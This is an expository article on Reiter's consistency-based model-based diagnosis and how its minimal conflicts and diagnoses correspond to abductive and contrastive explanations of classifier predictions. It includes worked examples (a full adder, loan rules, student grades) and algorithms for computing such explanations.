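# Explaining Machine-Learning Outputs by Model-Based Diagnosis: Minimal Conflicts, Minimal Diagnoses and Their Use to People

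## What is model-based diagnosis?

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence that took shape in the 1980s. A diagnostic program starts with a description of how a system behaves when it works correctly and an observation that contradicts that description, then finds which parts of the system, if faulty, could explain the contradiction. Engineers first used the method on electronic circuits. Later applications include software, spreadsheets, cars, aircraft and power grids (Rodler, 2023, *Don’t Treat the Symptom, Find the Cause!*). Researchers now also apply its mathematics to machine learning, to explain why a learned model gave the output it did.

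Many learned models are classifiers, which take a record of values and return a label, called a class. Each entry in the record is a feature, such as age or income, and a particular record together with the class the classifier gives it is an instance. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a bank client applying for a loan: 18 years old, a plumber, with an income of 70K, debts of 10K and a basic education. The bank's classifier, built from data on earlier applications, returns "No". The client asks why, and so might the bank executive who has to defend the decision. An applicant may want to know what to change, or whether the refusal was fair. The bank may want to know whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Inspecting the classifier rarely helps, since a large neural network consists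 of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

Explainable AI is the field that tries to answer such questions. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, remarks that researchers in this field have given little attention to consistency-based diagnosis, a form of model-based diagnosis that goes back to the logician and computer scientist Raymond Reiter. In consistency-based diagnosis, an explanation is whatever restores consistency between the model and the observation.

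### Reiter's theory

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) distinguished two ways to diagnose a fault. The first uses rules of thumb from experienced people about which part has usually failed when a machine behaves in a certain way. The medical program MYCIN worked this way. The second, which he called diagnosis from first principles, uses only the system's design and the observed behavior. It needs no history of past failures, so it can in principle diagnose a brand-new device.

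In Reiter's theory, a system consists of components and a system description (SD). The components are a finite list of parts, such as the gates of a circuit. SD is a set of logical sentences about how those parts behave and connect. The sentences use the predicate AB, for "abnormal". AB(c) means that component c is abnormal, and ¬AB(c) means that it is normal. A typical sentence is "if x is an and-gate and x is not abnormal, then its output is 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1". The observation (OBS) is a further set of sentences, such as those giving the values that a technician reads at the inputs and outputs.

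Now assume that every component is normal. If the combination

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component}

is inconsistent, meaning that its sentences cannot all be true together, then the system has a fault. The description and the observation stay as they are, so some of the normality assumptions have to go. Dropping all of them would usually remove the contradiction, but "everything is broken" is a useless thing to tell a repairer. Reiter therefore looked for sets of assumptions that are just large enough to drop. Four definitions carry the rest of the theory:

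- A **conflict** is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given SD and OBS.
- A **diagnosis** is a set of components such that treating them as abnormal, and all the others as normal, is consistent with SD and OBS.
- A conflict or diagnosis is **minimal** if no proper subset of it does the same job.
- It is **smallest** if no other has fewer members.

(Reiter himself kept the word "diagnosis" for the minimal ones. The wider usage came later and is now common.)

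A diagnosis is minimal if none of its members is superfluous. Every smallest diagnosis is therefore minimal, but a minimal diagnosis can have many more members than the smallest. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2014) uses a seven-gate subtraction circuit in which one faulty observation has 69 diagnoses. Eight of them are minimal, and only two of those are smallest. One of the smallest consists of an exclusive-or gate and an or-gate. Another minimal diagnosis has three members: the same exclusive-or gate, an inverter and an and-gate.

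At least one component in every conflict must be abnormal. A diagnosis must therefore include at least one member of every conflict; otherwise, all the components in some conflict would count as normal and the contradiction would return. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. Stern, Kalech and colleagues use the converse, that conflicts are also hitting sets of diagnoses. This symmetry is important when the system is a classifier.

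De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently reached the same characterization. Reiter's paper provides the formal proofs, while theirs presents a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine, and a method for deciding what to measure next. Both papers allow for several faults at once, whereas most earlier programs of this type assumed that only one component was broken. That assumption makes the search easy because the broken component must then appear in every conflict.

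Whoever writes the description chooses what counts as a component, and a diagnosis can contain only those components. If the list has gates but no wires, no diagnosis will include a wire. Reiter conceded that his theory could not handle accidental bridges between wires, because it needs a complete list, drawn up beforehand, of everything that might fail. The description can also be of an incorrect design. Rodler points out that a programmer looking for a bug can use the faulty program as the description and the result it should have given as the observation. The diagnoses are then sets of lines that might need changing.

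### A worked example: the full adder

Reiter's running example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and returns the total as two digits, a sum bit and a carry bit. It has five gates of three kinds. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, an and-gate when both are 1, and an or-gate when at least one is 1. The gates connect as follows:

- X1, an exclusive-or gate, takes the first and second inputs.
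- X2, an exclusive-or gate, takes the output of X1 and the third input. Its output is the sum bit.
- A1, an and-gate, takes the first and second inputs.
- A2, an and-gate, takes the third input and the output of X1.
- O1, an or-gate, takes the outputs of A1 and A2. Its output is the carry bit.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. They add up to two, which is 10 in binary, so the sum should be 0 and the carry 1. The physical circuit gives sum 1 and carry 0, so both outputs are wrong.

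The wrong sum bit leads to the first conflict. If X1 is normal, it receives 1 and 0 and outputs 1. If X2 is also normal, it receives that 1 and the third input, which is also 1, and outputs 0. But the observed sum is 1, so X1 and X2 cannot both be normal, and {X1, X2} is a conflict. It is minimal because either gate could be normal if the other were faulty.

The wrong carry bit leads to the second conflict. If X1 is normal, it outputs 1. If A2 is also normal, it receives two 1s and outputs 1. If O1 is normal too, it receives that 1 and outputs 1, but the observed carry is 0. So {X1, A2, O1} is a conflict. A1 is not in it because an or-gate with a 1 on one input outputs 1 whatever its other input is. The two minimal conflicts determine all the others, since any larger set that contains one of them is also a conflict. In total, ten of the 32 possible sets of gates are conflicts.

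The diagnoses now follow from picking one member out of each conflict. Take X1 from the first conflict: it belongs to the second as well, so {X1} already hits both. Take X2 instead, and the second conflict still needs a member. Adding X1 gives {X1, X2}, which is not minimal since {X1} suffices. Adding A2 or O1 gives {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, and neither can lose a member. The adder therefore has three minimal diagnoses, {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, of which {X1} is the smallest. For each there is a way for the gates to behave that reproduces the observation:

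| Abnormal gates | X1 | X2 (sum) | A1 | A2 | O1 (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2, A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2, O1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fault in X1 alone can make both outputs wrong because X1 feeds both halves of the circuit. Reiter observes that a single fault is more likely than several if components fail independently. This preference depends on probability, though, and all three diagnoses are equally possible by logic alone.

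### Weak and strong fault models

A1 appears in none of the three minimal diagnoses, but this does not prove that A1 works. Because of the form of the description, the set {X1, A1} is also a diagnosis of the adder, though not a minimal one.

Every sentence about a gate in the adder's description has the form "if this gate is not abnormal, then it behaves like this". Such a description is a weak fault model because it places no constraint on how an abnormal gate behaves. An abnormal gate may output anything, including the correct value, as a broken part in a real machine can. Calling one more gate abnormal therefore only removes a constraint, and removing a constraint from a consistent set of sentences cannot make the set inconsistent. Hence every superset of a diagnosis is also a diagnosis. Of the adder's 32 sets of gates, 22 are diagnoses, and the three minimal ones represent them all. De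 Kleer and Williams relied on the same fact to keep their program manageable. It stored only the minimal candidates, since the full list grows exponentially with the number of components.

A strong fault model adds sentences about abnormal behaviour. Reiter's language allowed such sentences, and he gives one stating that a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted. According to *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, researchers introduced behavioural modes in 1989, typically one normal mode and several faulty ones for each component. Knowledge of how components fail can rule out far-fetched diagnoses, but supersets of a diagnosis may then no longer be diagnoses.

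*Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990; journal version 1992) uses two inverters in a row to show the problem. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so an input of 0 should come out of the pair as 0, but it comes out as 1. Under a weak model, the first inverter may be at fault, or the second, or both. Now suppose we also know that a broken inverter can fail in only two ways: its output sticks at 0, or it passes its input straight through. If both were broken, the first would turn its input of 0 into 0 under either fault, and so would the second. The pair would then output 0, not the observed 1. So the two inverters cannot both be broken, although either one alone can be.

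The same thing happens in the adder under another strong rule that de Kleer and colleagues discuss, which says that a component is abnormal exactly when its output is wrong for its present inputs. {X1} is still a diagnosis, but {X1, A1} is not, because an abnormal A1 would output 1 instead of 0 and a normal O1 would then make the carry 1, contrary to the observation. {X1, A1, O1} is a diagnosis, because an abnormal O1 would output 0 instead of 1. Under such a model, the minimal diagnoses are not enough to determine the other diagnoses.

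Their paper also establishes exactly when the minimal diagnoses suffice. An ordinary conflict is a statement that at least one of a set of components is abnormal. A strong model can also imply other kinds of statements, such as "at least one of these two inverters is normal". Every superset of a minimal diagnosis is a diagnosis if and only if all the minimal statements that follow from the description and the observation are ordinary conflicts. Weak models always meet this condition. For other cases, they proposed the kernel diagnosis, which marks some components as abnormal and some as normal and leaves the rest open, because every way of filling in the rest gives a diagnosis. With the fault modes included, the inverters have two kernel diagnoses: the first abnormal and the second normal, or the reverse. Kernel diagnoses correctly describe the whole space of diagnoses, but there can be very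 many of them, and much later work has kept to weak models.

### Narrowing the list by measurement

Model-based diagnosis gives the human diagnostician a list of candidates, only one of which names the parts that are actually broken. Rodler (2022), in *How should I compute my candidates?*, distinguishes two ways to deal with a long list. One is to rank the candidates by size or probability, which works well if the right one is near the top but guarantees nothing otherwise. The other is to measure something else in the system and compute the candidates again.

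For the adder, a technician could narrow the minimal diagnoses to one with at most two measurements. The first is on the wire that leaves X1. If it reads 0, X1 is broken, because its inputs of 1 and 0 should produce a 1, and {X1} is the only minimal diagnosis left. If it reads 1, {X1} is ruled out, and {X2, A2} and {X2, O1} remain. The technician would then measure the output of A2, where a 0 leaves {X2, A2} and a 1 leaves {X2, O1}.

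A measurement can also add minimal diagnoses to the list. If the technician starts with the output of A2 and reads 1, that refutes {X1} and {X2, A2} and leaves {X2, O1}. But it also makes {X1, A2, O1} minimal, which was already a diagnosis but not a minimal one. Reiter proved that when every existing diagnosis predicts whether a given result will occur, and it does occur, any new minimal diagnosis is a proper superset of one that the result has refuted. In another of his examples, a single measurement refutes all four minimal diagnoses. Each predicts that a certain wire will carry 4 or 6, but the reading is 5, and four new minimal diagnoses, each with three components, replace them.

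Reiter left open which measurement to make. De Kleer and Williams used probabilities to choose it. Their program requires an estimate of how often each component fails and assumes that failures are independent. From these it computes a probability p for each candidate and then the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when many candidates are about equally likely and near zero when one dominates. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the expected entropy afterwards, averaged over the possible readings, and it recommends the measurement for which this is lowest. It plans only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation.

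One of De Kleer and Williams's test cases shows both the strength of the method and a danger in it. The device has three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier should output 6. The first adder sums the first two multipliers' outputs and the second adder sums the last two, so both final outputs should be 12. De Kleer and Williams introduced two faults: the second multiplier's result is 2 too low and the second adder's is 2 too high. These errors cancel at the second output, which reads 12, so only the first output is visibly wrong, at 10. With a failure probability of 0.01 for every component, the program's two leading candidates are the first adder and the first multiplier, at 0.478 each. It recommends measuring the first multiplier's output to separate them. The reading is 6, the correct value, and the probability that the first adder alone is broken rises to 0.942, although that adder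 is working.

The first adder is actually working. The next measurement, a reading of 4 at the second multiplier, reveals this, and another at the third multiplier raises the probability of the true pair of faults to 0.970. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a diagnostician can stop once a candidate's probability nears some threshold, such as 0.9. In this case, a technician following that rule would have replaced a working part. De Kleer and Williams call the fault unusual, however, and advise a higher threshold where a mistaken diagnosis would be expensive.

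## How does explaining a prediction become a diagnosis problem?

Reiter's theory can apply beyond machines because it takes a list of components and some sentences that contradict each other when every component is normal. A classifier can provide both, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) briefly shows. The paper surveys formal explainability, the branch of explainable AI that uses automated logical reasoning to obtain explanations with guarantees.

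### From features to components

Suppose a classifier has m features, and write κ(x) for the class it gives to an input x. The instance to explain consists of the values v₁, …, vₘ (v for short) and the class c, so κ(v) = c. The translation has three steps:

1. Each feature is a component.
2. A feature is normal if it keeps the value it has in the instance. For each feature i, the system description therefore contains the sentence "AB(i) or xᵢ = vᵢ".
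3. The observation is that the class is something other than c, that is, κ(x) ≠ c.

If every feature is normal, then x is v, and the classifier gives v the class c. This contradicts the observation, so at least one feature must be abnormal. The description allows an abnormal feature to take any of its possible values, including its value in v, so it is a weak fault model, like the description of the full adder.

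What does a conflict amount to here? The members of a conflict cannot all be normal, so a set X of features is a conflict if no input that agrees with the instance on X gets a class other than c. With ∀ for "for every" and → for "implies", the condition is:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

Such a set is sufficient for the prediction. As long as its features keep their values, the class is c whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient set is an **abductive explanation**, and it answers "why this class?".

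A set Y is a diagnosis if treating only its features as abnormal removes the contradiction. For that to happen, some input must agree with the instance everywhere outside Y and yet get a different class. With ∃ for "there is", the condition is:

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

Such a set can change the prediction. A minimal one is a **contrastive explanation**, and it answers "why not some other class?" So the minimal conflicts are the abductive explanations, and the minimal diagnoses are the contrastive ones.

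Adding features to a sufficient set, or to a set that can change the prediction, preserves that property. Marques-Silva concludes that checking whether a set is minimal only requires trying to remove each member on its own, not testing all its subsets.

### A worked example: the loan

Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a sufficient income and, in addition, either a steady job or collateral, meaning property that the bank could seize if the repayments stopped. All three features are yes-or-no. An applicant who has all three gets the loan and asks why. There are eight ways to divide the features into those that keep their values and those that are free to vary:

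| Fixed features | Free features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | income, job, collateral | refusal possible |
| income | job, collateral | refusal possible |
| job | income, collateral | refusal possible |
| collateral | income, job | refusal possible |
| job, collateral | income | refusal possible |
| income, job | collateral | always approved |
| income, collateral | job | always approved |
| income, job, collateral | none | always approved |

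The sufficient sets are the fixed features in the last three rows. Two of them are minimal, so the abductive explanations are {income, job} and {income, collateral}. The sets that can change the prediction are the free features in the first five rows, and the minimal ones, {income} and {job, collateral}, are the contrastive explanations. The applicant got the loan because of the income and the job, or equally because of the income and the collateral. The bank would have refused if the income had been missing, or if both the job and the collateral had been.

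These sets depend on the applicant as well as on the bank's rule. A second applicant, with an income and a job but no collateral, also gets the loan. This applicant's only abductive explanation is {income, job}, and the contrastive explanations are {income} and {job}, so losing the job alone would now lead to a refusal.

Anyone could find the answers by reading a rule this short, but reading a model can mislead even when the model is small. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a decision tree, a classifier that tests one feature after another until it reaches a class. This tree classifies tic-tac-toe boards by five yes-or-no features, each stating whether a certain square holds an X. For one board, the tree tests all five features before it predicts class 1, so someone who reads off the tests would give a five-part explanation. But the only abductive explanation has two parts, an X in the top-right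 corner and another in the bottom-right. With those two in place, the tree predicts class 1 whatever the values of the other three features.

### Each kind of explanation determines the other

Each row of the loan table pairs a set of fixed features with its complement, the remaining features, and gives one result for both. One result is enough because a set is sufficient exactly when its complement cannot change the prediction. This equivalence, on which the rest depends, follows from the formulas because each is the negation of the other when Y is the complement of X.

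If a set of features Y fails to hit some abductive explanation X, then X lies entirely within the complement of Y. The complement is therefore sufficient, and Y cannot change the prediction. Conversely, if Y cannot change the prediction, then its complement is sufficient, and removing superfluous features from the complement one by one leaves an abductive explanation that Y fails to hit. So the sets that can change the prediction are exactly the hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and the minimal ones, the contrastive explanations, are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with "is sufficient" and "can change the prediction" exchanged shows that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones.

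The loan confirms this. To hit both {income, job} and {income, collateral}, one can take income alone, or job and collateral together.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, first stated this duality for classifiers. They took a different approach, using concepts from research on satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Researchers in that field often divide an inconsistent set into hard conditions, which must be kept, and soft ones, which can be removed. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a minimal set of soft conditions that contradicts the hard ones. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal set of soft conditions whose removal restores consistency. Ignatiev and colleagues treated the classifier and the statement "the class is not c" as hard, and the instance's feature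 values as soft. The MUSes are then the abductive explanations, and the MCSes are the contrastive ones. Their one-sentence proof of the duality combines these two facts with a theorem and a corollary from Reiter's 1987 paper.

Two useful consequences follow. A feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one, so the full set of either kind identifies the same features as relevant to the prediction. And if a feature belongs to every abductive explanation, as income does for the first applicant, changing that feature alone can change the prediction, because it hits all of those explanations by itself.

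The duality can also reveal that a list of explanations is incomplete, as it does for an example in the paper that introduced it. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. Its rule has the same form as the loan rule: the person reads the item if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, they give {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation. If it were the only one, {thread} would be a contrastive explanation. But changing the item to a follow-up would not change the prediction, since the author is known. The missing abductive explanation is {length, author}. It is easy to overlook when inspecting the tree, because the tree does not test the author of an item that starts a new thread.

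### Flipping a feature instead of freeing it

Bertossi derives a classifier's diagnoses from the theory of actual causality instead, in which one tests whether something is a cause by changing it. His features are Boolean (0 or 1), and an abnormal feature always takes the opposite of its value in the instance. For a feature whose value is 1, the description contains the sentence "x is 1 if and only if x is not abnormal". Much as before, Bertossi assumes that the classifier works correctly, since there is no reason to suspect its logic, and requires the output to be the opposite of what it was.

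Requiring abnormal features to flip is a strong fault model, so a superset of a diagnosis may not be a diagnosis. Bertossi's example is a circuit with four inputs that outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and either x₂ is 1 or x₃ and x₄ are both 1. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0) it outputs 0. Flipping x₂ changes the output to 1, so {x₂} is a diagnosis. Flipping x₁ as well changes the output back to 0, so {x₁, x₂} is not a diagnosis. It would be one if abnormal features could take either value, because x₁ could then stay at 1. Of the 16 sets of features, 12 are diagnoses when abnormal features can take either value, but only five are when they must flip.

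Even so, the minimal diagnoses are {x₂} and {x₄} in both cases, and the two versions always have the same minimal diagnoses. Freeing the features in a set Y allows any subset of them to be flipped. So Y is a diagnosis in the free version if and only if some subset of Y, possibly Y itself, is a diagnosis in the flipped version. Going from flipping to freeing therefore adds only supersets of existing diagnoses, which doesn't affect which sets are minimal.

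Every feature in a minimal diagnosis must change. If one of them could keep its old value, the set without it would also be a diagnosis, so the original set would not be minimal. For Boolean features, a contrastive explanation therefore also fixes the new input, since each feature has only one other value. When features have more values, the two versions differ. In another of Marques-Silva's examples, a classifier decides whether an animal is a dolphin, and one of the features is a length of 3, 4 or 5. It classifies a certain animal of length 5 as a dolphin, and would still do so at length 3 but not at length 4. Marques-Silva's translation handles this case without adjustment and gives {length} as a contrastive explanation, because some other length changes the class. Flipping has no obvious meaning here, since length has two other possible values. Bertossi limits his paper to Boolean features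 and expects the extension to features with more values to be difficult.

### How good is the analogy?

Unlike the technician's adder, which gives wrong outputs, the bank's classifier in the loan example works as its builders intended. The applicant's data are also correct, and the "observation" is a refusal that never happened. Marques-Silva concedes that the reduction may look "somewhat artificial" and suggests a variation in which κ is part of the system description and is assumed to work correctly. This division would be more natural, but it would not change any explanation, because Reiter's definitions depend only on the description and the observation taken together.

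The analogy fails more seriously over uncertainty. The adder has three minimal diagnoses, at most one of which names exactly the broken gates, and measurements can eliminate the others. The applicant's two contrastive explanations are both true, and no further measurement could refute either, because the feature values, the class and the classifier are already known. There are no failure probabilities to estimate, and a one-feature explanation is no more likely to be correct than a two-feature one. De Kleer and Williams's method for choosing the next measurement therefore doesn't apply, and anyone who wants to show a user one explanation out of many needs some basis other than probability for choosing it.

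The analogy between explanation and diagnosis is closest when something may really be wrong. Suppose a bank trusts its classifier but knows that a refusal was a mistake. At least one of the recorded values must then be incorrect, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of values that could account for the refusal if someone had mistyped them. Each set is a diagnosis in the ordinary sense, and checking a value against the applicant's documents is a measurement. If the classifier were at fault, the components to diagnose would have to be parts of the classifier instead of the recorded values.

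The artificiality does no harm to the mathematics, since Reiter's theorem holds whether the contradictory sentences describe a broken adder or an imaginary refusal.

This also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Bertossi writes that explainable AI research has neglected consistency-based diagnosis, in contrast to the larger body of recent work on abduction. Yet researchers in the field regularly cite Reiter's theory of consistency-based diagnosis. Ignatiev and colleagues cited one of Reiter's theorems by number in 2020, Marques-Silva's survey spelled out the reduction in 2022, and Marques-Silva credited Reiter again in 2026.

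Researchers who explain machine-learning predictions adopted Reiter's duality theorem but not most of his theory of diagnosis. Ignatiev and colleagues state their results in terms of unsatisfiable and correction subsets. These terms come from satisfiability research, where Reiter's duality had been in use long before. Marques-Silva treats explanation as abduction and presents diagnosis as one of several alternatives in a section of additional notes. He remarks there that it would be interesting to see how well diagnosis tools scale when applied to explanation, so he evidently regarded the question as open in 2022.

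Bertossi's paper, in turn, cites neither the 2020 paper nor the 2022 survey. It lists closer connections between diagnosis and abductive explanations as a topic for future work, although one such connection, the hitting-set duality, was already more than five years old. Bertossi is right about the framework, but logic-based researchers had been studying minimal diagnoses since 2020 under the name "contrastive explanations". His own addition is the link to causal responsibility, a way of scoring how much each feature contributes.

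### Is it really abduction?

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) recently disputed whether abductive explanations deserve the name, writing in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that the term "is misused". Most of the work on abduction they cite comes from program verification, where an explanation can be any logical formula that implies the result. An abductive explanation of a prediction, by contrast, can only list features and hold them at the values of one instance.

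Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a 2026 survey by largely the same researchers, give an example that shows what is at stake. A small neural network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which can be any number from 0 to 4. It predicts the first class exactly when

2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 · max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The input (1, 1, 3) gets the first class, and one abductive explanation is {x₁, x₃}, because x₂ makes no difference as long as x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 3. In the cube of possible inputs, this explanation covers a line segment, which has no volume. The formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 also guarantees the first class, because x₂ is at most 4 and the right-hand side of the inequality is then zero. It covers half the cube and expresses a relation between two features, which no list of fixed values can do. Labbaf and colleagues call such a formula a space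 explanation.

In the invited conference talk *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) dismisses the objection as a "disconcerting qualm". The reply uses a standard definition of abduction that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob published in 1995. Under that definition, an abduction problem consists of a background theory, a list of available hypotheses and a manifestation to be explained. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the manifestation. When the problem is to explain a prediction, the theory is the classifier, the hypotheses are the statements "feature i keeps its value", and the manifestation is the statement "the class is c". Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory, because the instance makes them all true. The only remaining requirement is that the set, together with the theory, implies the class,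 and the minimal sets that do so are the abductive explanations.

Abductive explanations are therefore abduction on a standard definition, with a short list of permitted hypotheses. Kolárik and colleagues repeat that people often misuse the notion, but they also define abductive explanations as a special case of their general scheme of abduction. That leaves little to disagree about except how wide the choice of hypotheses should be.

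A stranger feature of the usage, which Marques-Silva's reply touches on, is that every hypothesis is known to be true from the start. Abduction normally ends in a conjecture that may be wrong, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Here the applicant really does have the income and the job, so the consistency condition, which in other settings eliminates impossible conjectures, eliminates nothing.

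The reply does not answer the more substantial complaint, that lists of fixed values cannot express relations between features. But richer formulas can be much longer. Labbaf and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on a neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. On average, an abductive explanation left 38% of the features free and fixed the other eight or so. Their space explanations let every feature vary somewhat, but contained 51 inequalities on average. They concede that such formulas can be too complicated to read and recommend simplifying them or concentrating on a few features at a time.

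### Other names for the same sets

Several groups of researchers arrived at these sets separately, and each brought its own vocabulary:

| Diagnosis | Explanation | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| minimal conflict | abductive explanation, prime-implicant (PI) explanation, sufficient reason | minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) |
| minimal diagnosis | contrastive explanation | minimal correction subset (MCS) |

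Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche introduced PI-explanations in 2018 for classifiers with two classes. The definition of abductive explanations followed in 2019, and Marques-Silva describes the two definitions as equivalent. An implicant of a statement is a combination of conditions that guarantees the statement, and it is prime if every condition is needed for that guarantee. An abductive explanation is a prime implicant of "the class is c" whose conditions are all true of the instance. It was later also called a "sufficient reason".

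Contrastive explanations can differ from prime implicates because they depend on one person's actual values, while prime implicates describe the classifier as a whole. An implicate is a statement of the form "at least one of these conditions is true" that holds whenever the class is c, and a prime implicate is a minimal one. For the loan, the prime implicates of approval are "income" and "job or collateral". These match the contrastive explanations for the applicant who has all three. The second applicant has no collateral, so the contrastive explanations are {income} and {job}.

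Contrastive explanations also differ from counterfactual ones, although Marques-Silva notes that some authors use the terms interchangeably. Kolárik and colleagues, for instance, mention the two together and give "necessary reason" as another name. A contrastive explanation is only a set of features, whereas a counterfactual explanation is a complete input with values changed so that it gets a different class. For the dolphin, {length} is a contrastive explanation and "the same animal with a length of 4" is a counterfactual one.

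The set of features changed in a counterfactual may not be minimal. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, the published version of their duality paper, that the set is minimal, and indeed the smallest possible, if the counterfactual is the nearest one by number of features changed. Other distance measures do not guarantee this. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when a + b is at least 10, and the instance has a = 4 and b = 4. By straight-line distance, the nearest input classified "yes" is a = 5 and b = 5, which changes both features. But raising either feature alone to 6 is enough, so the contrastive explanations are {a} and {b}.

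A contrastive explanation may also fail to answer a person's question when the classifier has more than two classes, because the definition requires only a different class, not the one the person had in mind. A rule for student grades in Marques-Silva's survey illustrates this. The final score is either the project mark or a weighted average of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework, whichever is higher. A score of 9 or more earns an A, 7 or more a B, and 5 or more a C. A student with 8 for the quiz, 7 for the exam, 8 for the homework and 0 for the project scores 7.4, a B. The set {quiz} is a contrastive explanation, since a quiz mark of 0 would lower the score to 5 and the grade to a C. But this doesn't help a student who asks "why not an A?", because even a perfect quiz would raise the score only to 8, which is still a B.

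## How are the minimal sets computed, and for which models?

The loan table had eight rows, one for each way of dividing three features into fixed and free ones. Each extra feature doubles the number of rows, so 30 features give more than a billion, and nobody could fill in such a table for a photograph. Programs that compute explanations examine only some of the rows and use an automated reasoner to work out each one.

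### The question for the oracle

Each row requires deciding whether some input agrees with the instance on the fixed features but gets another class. An automated reasoner that can decide this is called an oracle. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey describes several kinds. A SAT solver handles conditions on true-or-false variables, an SMT solver can also handle arithmetic, and a MILP solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. There are also specialized verifiers for neural networks.

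The program translates the classifier into a form the oracle can process, then adds the values of the fixed features and the condition κ(x) ≠ c. If no input meets all these conditions, the fixed features are sufficient. Otherwise the oracle returns such an input, called a counterexample.

The student in the previous section got a B and asked "why not an A?". Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* that a contrastive explanation can easily target a particular class. To answer the student, we replace the condition "the grade is not B" with "the grade is A". The minimal sets are then {exam} and {project}, since a perfect exam would raise the score to 9.2 and a perfect project to 10.

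### Deletion: one minimal set

The simplest algorithm finds one abductive explanation by deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Pick a feature that has not had its turn and ask the oracle whether the prediction could change if this feature were free too.
3. If it could not, leave the feature free for good. If it could, fix the feature again and keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn. The features still fixed are an abductive explanation.

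For the applicant with an income, a job and collateral, the order income, job, collateral gives this run:

| Feature tried | Features still fixed | Refusal possible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | job, collateral | yes | keep income |
| job | income, collateral | no | drop job |
| collateral | income | yes | keep collateral |

The result is {income, collateral}. If the order is income, collateral, job, the program drops collateral instead and returns {income, job}. Someone has to choose the order, and the order alone determines which set the program returns. Nothing about the applicant or the bank favors either set.

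One pass is enough. If the prediction can change when a set of features is free, it can still change when more features are free, so a feature that the program has kept never becomes unnecessary.

The same procedure finds a contrastive explanation if it starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each fixed only if the prediction can still change. It returns {job, collateral} if it tries income, then job, then collateral, and {income} if it tries job first.

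Deletion needs one oracle call per feature. If a sufficient set is already known, the program can start from it and make fewer calls. Other algorithms, such as QuickXplain, try to remove several features at once.

### The hitting-set loop: a smallest set

Deletion guarantees a minimal set, which may be much larger than the smallest. Marques-Silva's survey gives a different algorithm for finding a smallest abductive explanation. It builds up a collection of sets, each of which every sufficient set must hit:

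1. Start with an empty collection.
2. Compute a smallest hitting set of the collection and fix only those features.
3. Ask the oracle for an input with another class. If there is none, stop: the fixed features are a smallest abductive explanation.
4. Otherwise, list the features whose values in the counterexample differ from the instance, add this list to the collection and return to step 2.

Any sufficient set must contain a feature from each list, because otherwise it would allow the counterexample that produced the list. So no sufficient set can be smaller than a smallest hitting set of the lists found so far. Once that hitting set is itself sufficient, it is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size.

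In the loan example, the program begins with nothing fixed. Suppose the oracle returns an applicant with no income, job or collateral. This gives the first list, {income, job, collateral}, which the program might hit with {job}. The oracle then returns an applicant who lacks only an income, which adds the list {income}. The set {income} hits both lists, but an applicant with only an income would be refused, which adds {job, collateral}. A smallest hitting set of the three lists has two members, for instance {income, job}. With those fixed, no refusal is possible, so the program stops after four oracle calls.

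Finding a smallest hitting set is a hard problem in general, and the loop may need very many rounds. The search for a smallest contrastive explanation is easier to set up, because a MaxSAT solver can look directly for an input with another class that keeps as many feature values as possible. Such a solver satisfies as many optional conditions as it can while meeting all the compulsory ones.

### Enumeration: all sets of both kinds

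A user who rejects one explanation may ask for another. The MARCO algorithm, also called eMUS, finds both abductive and contrastive explanations as it runs. A program that first computed all the contrastive explanations and then derived the abductive ones by duality might never reach the first abductive one, because there are often exponentially many contrastive explanations.

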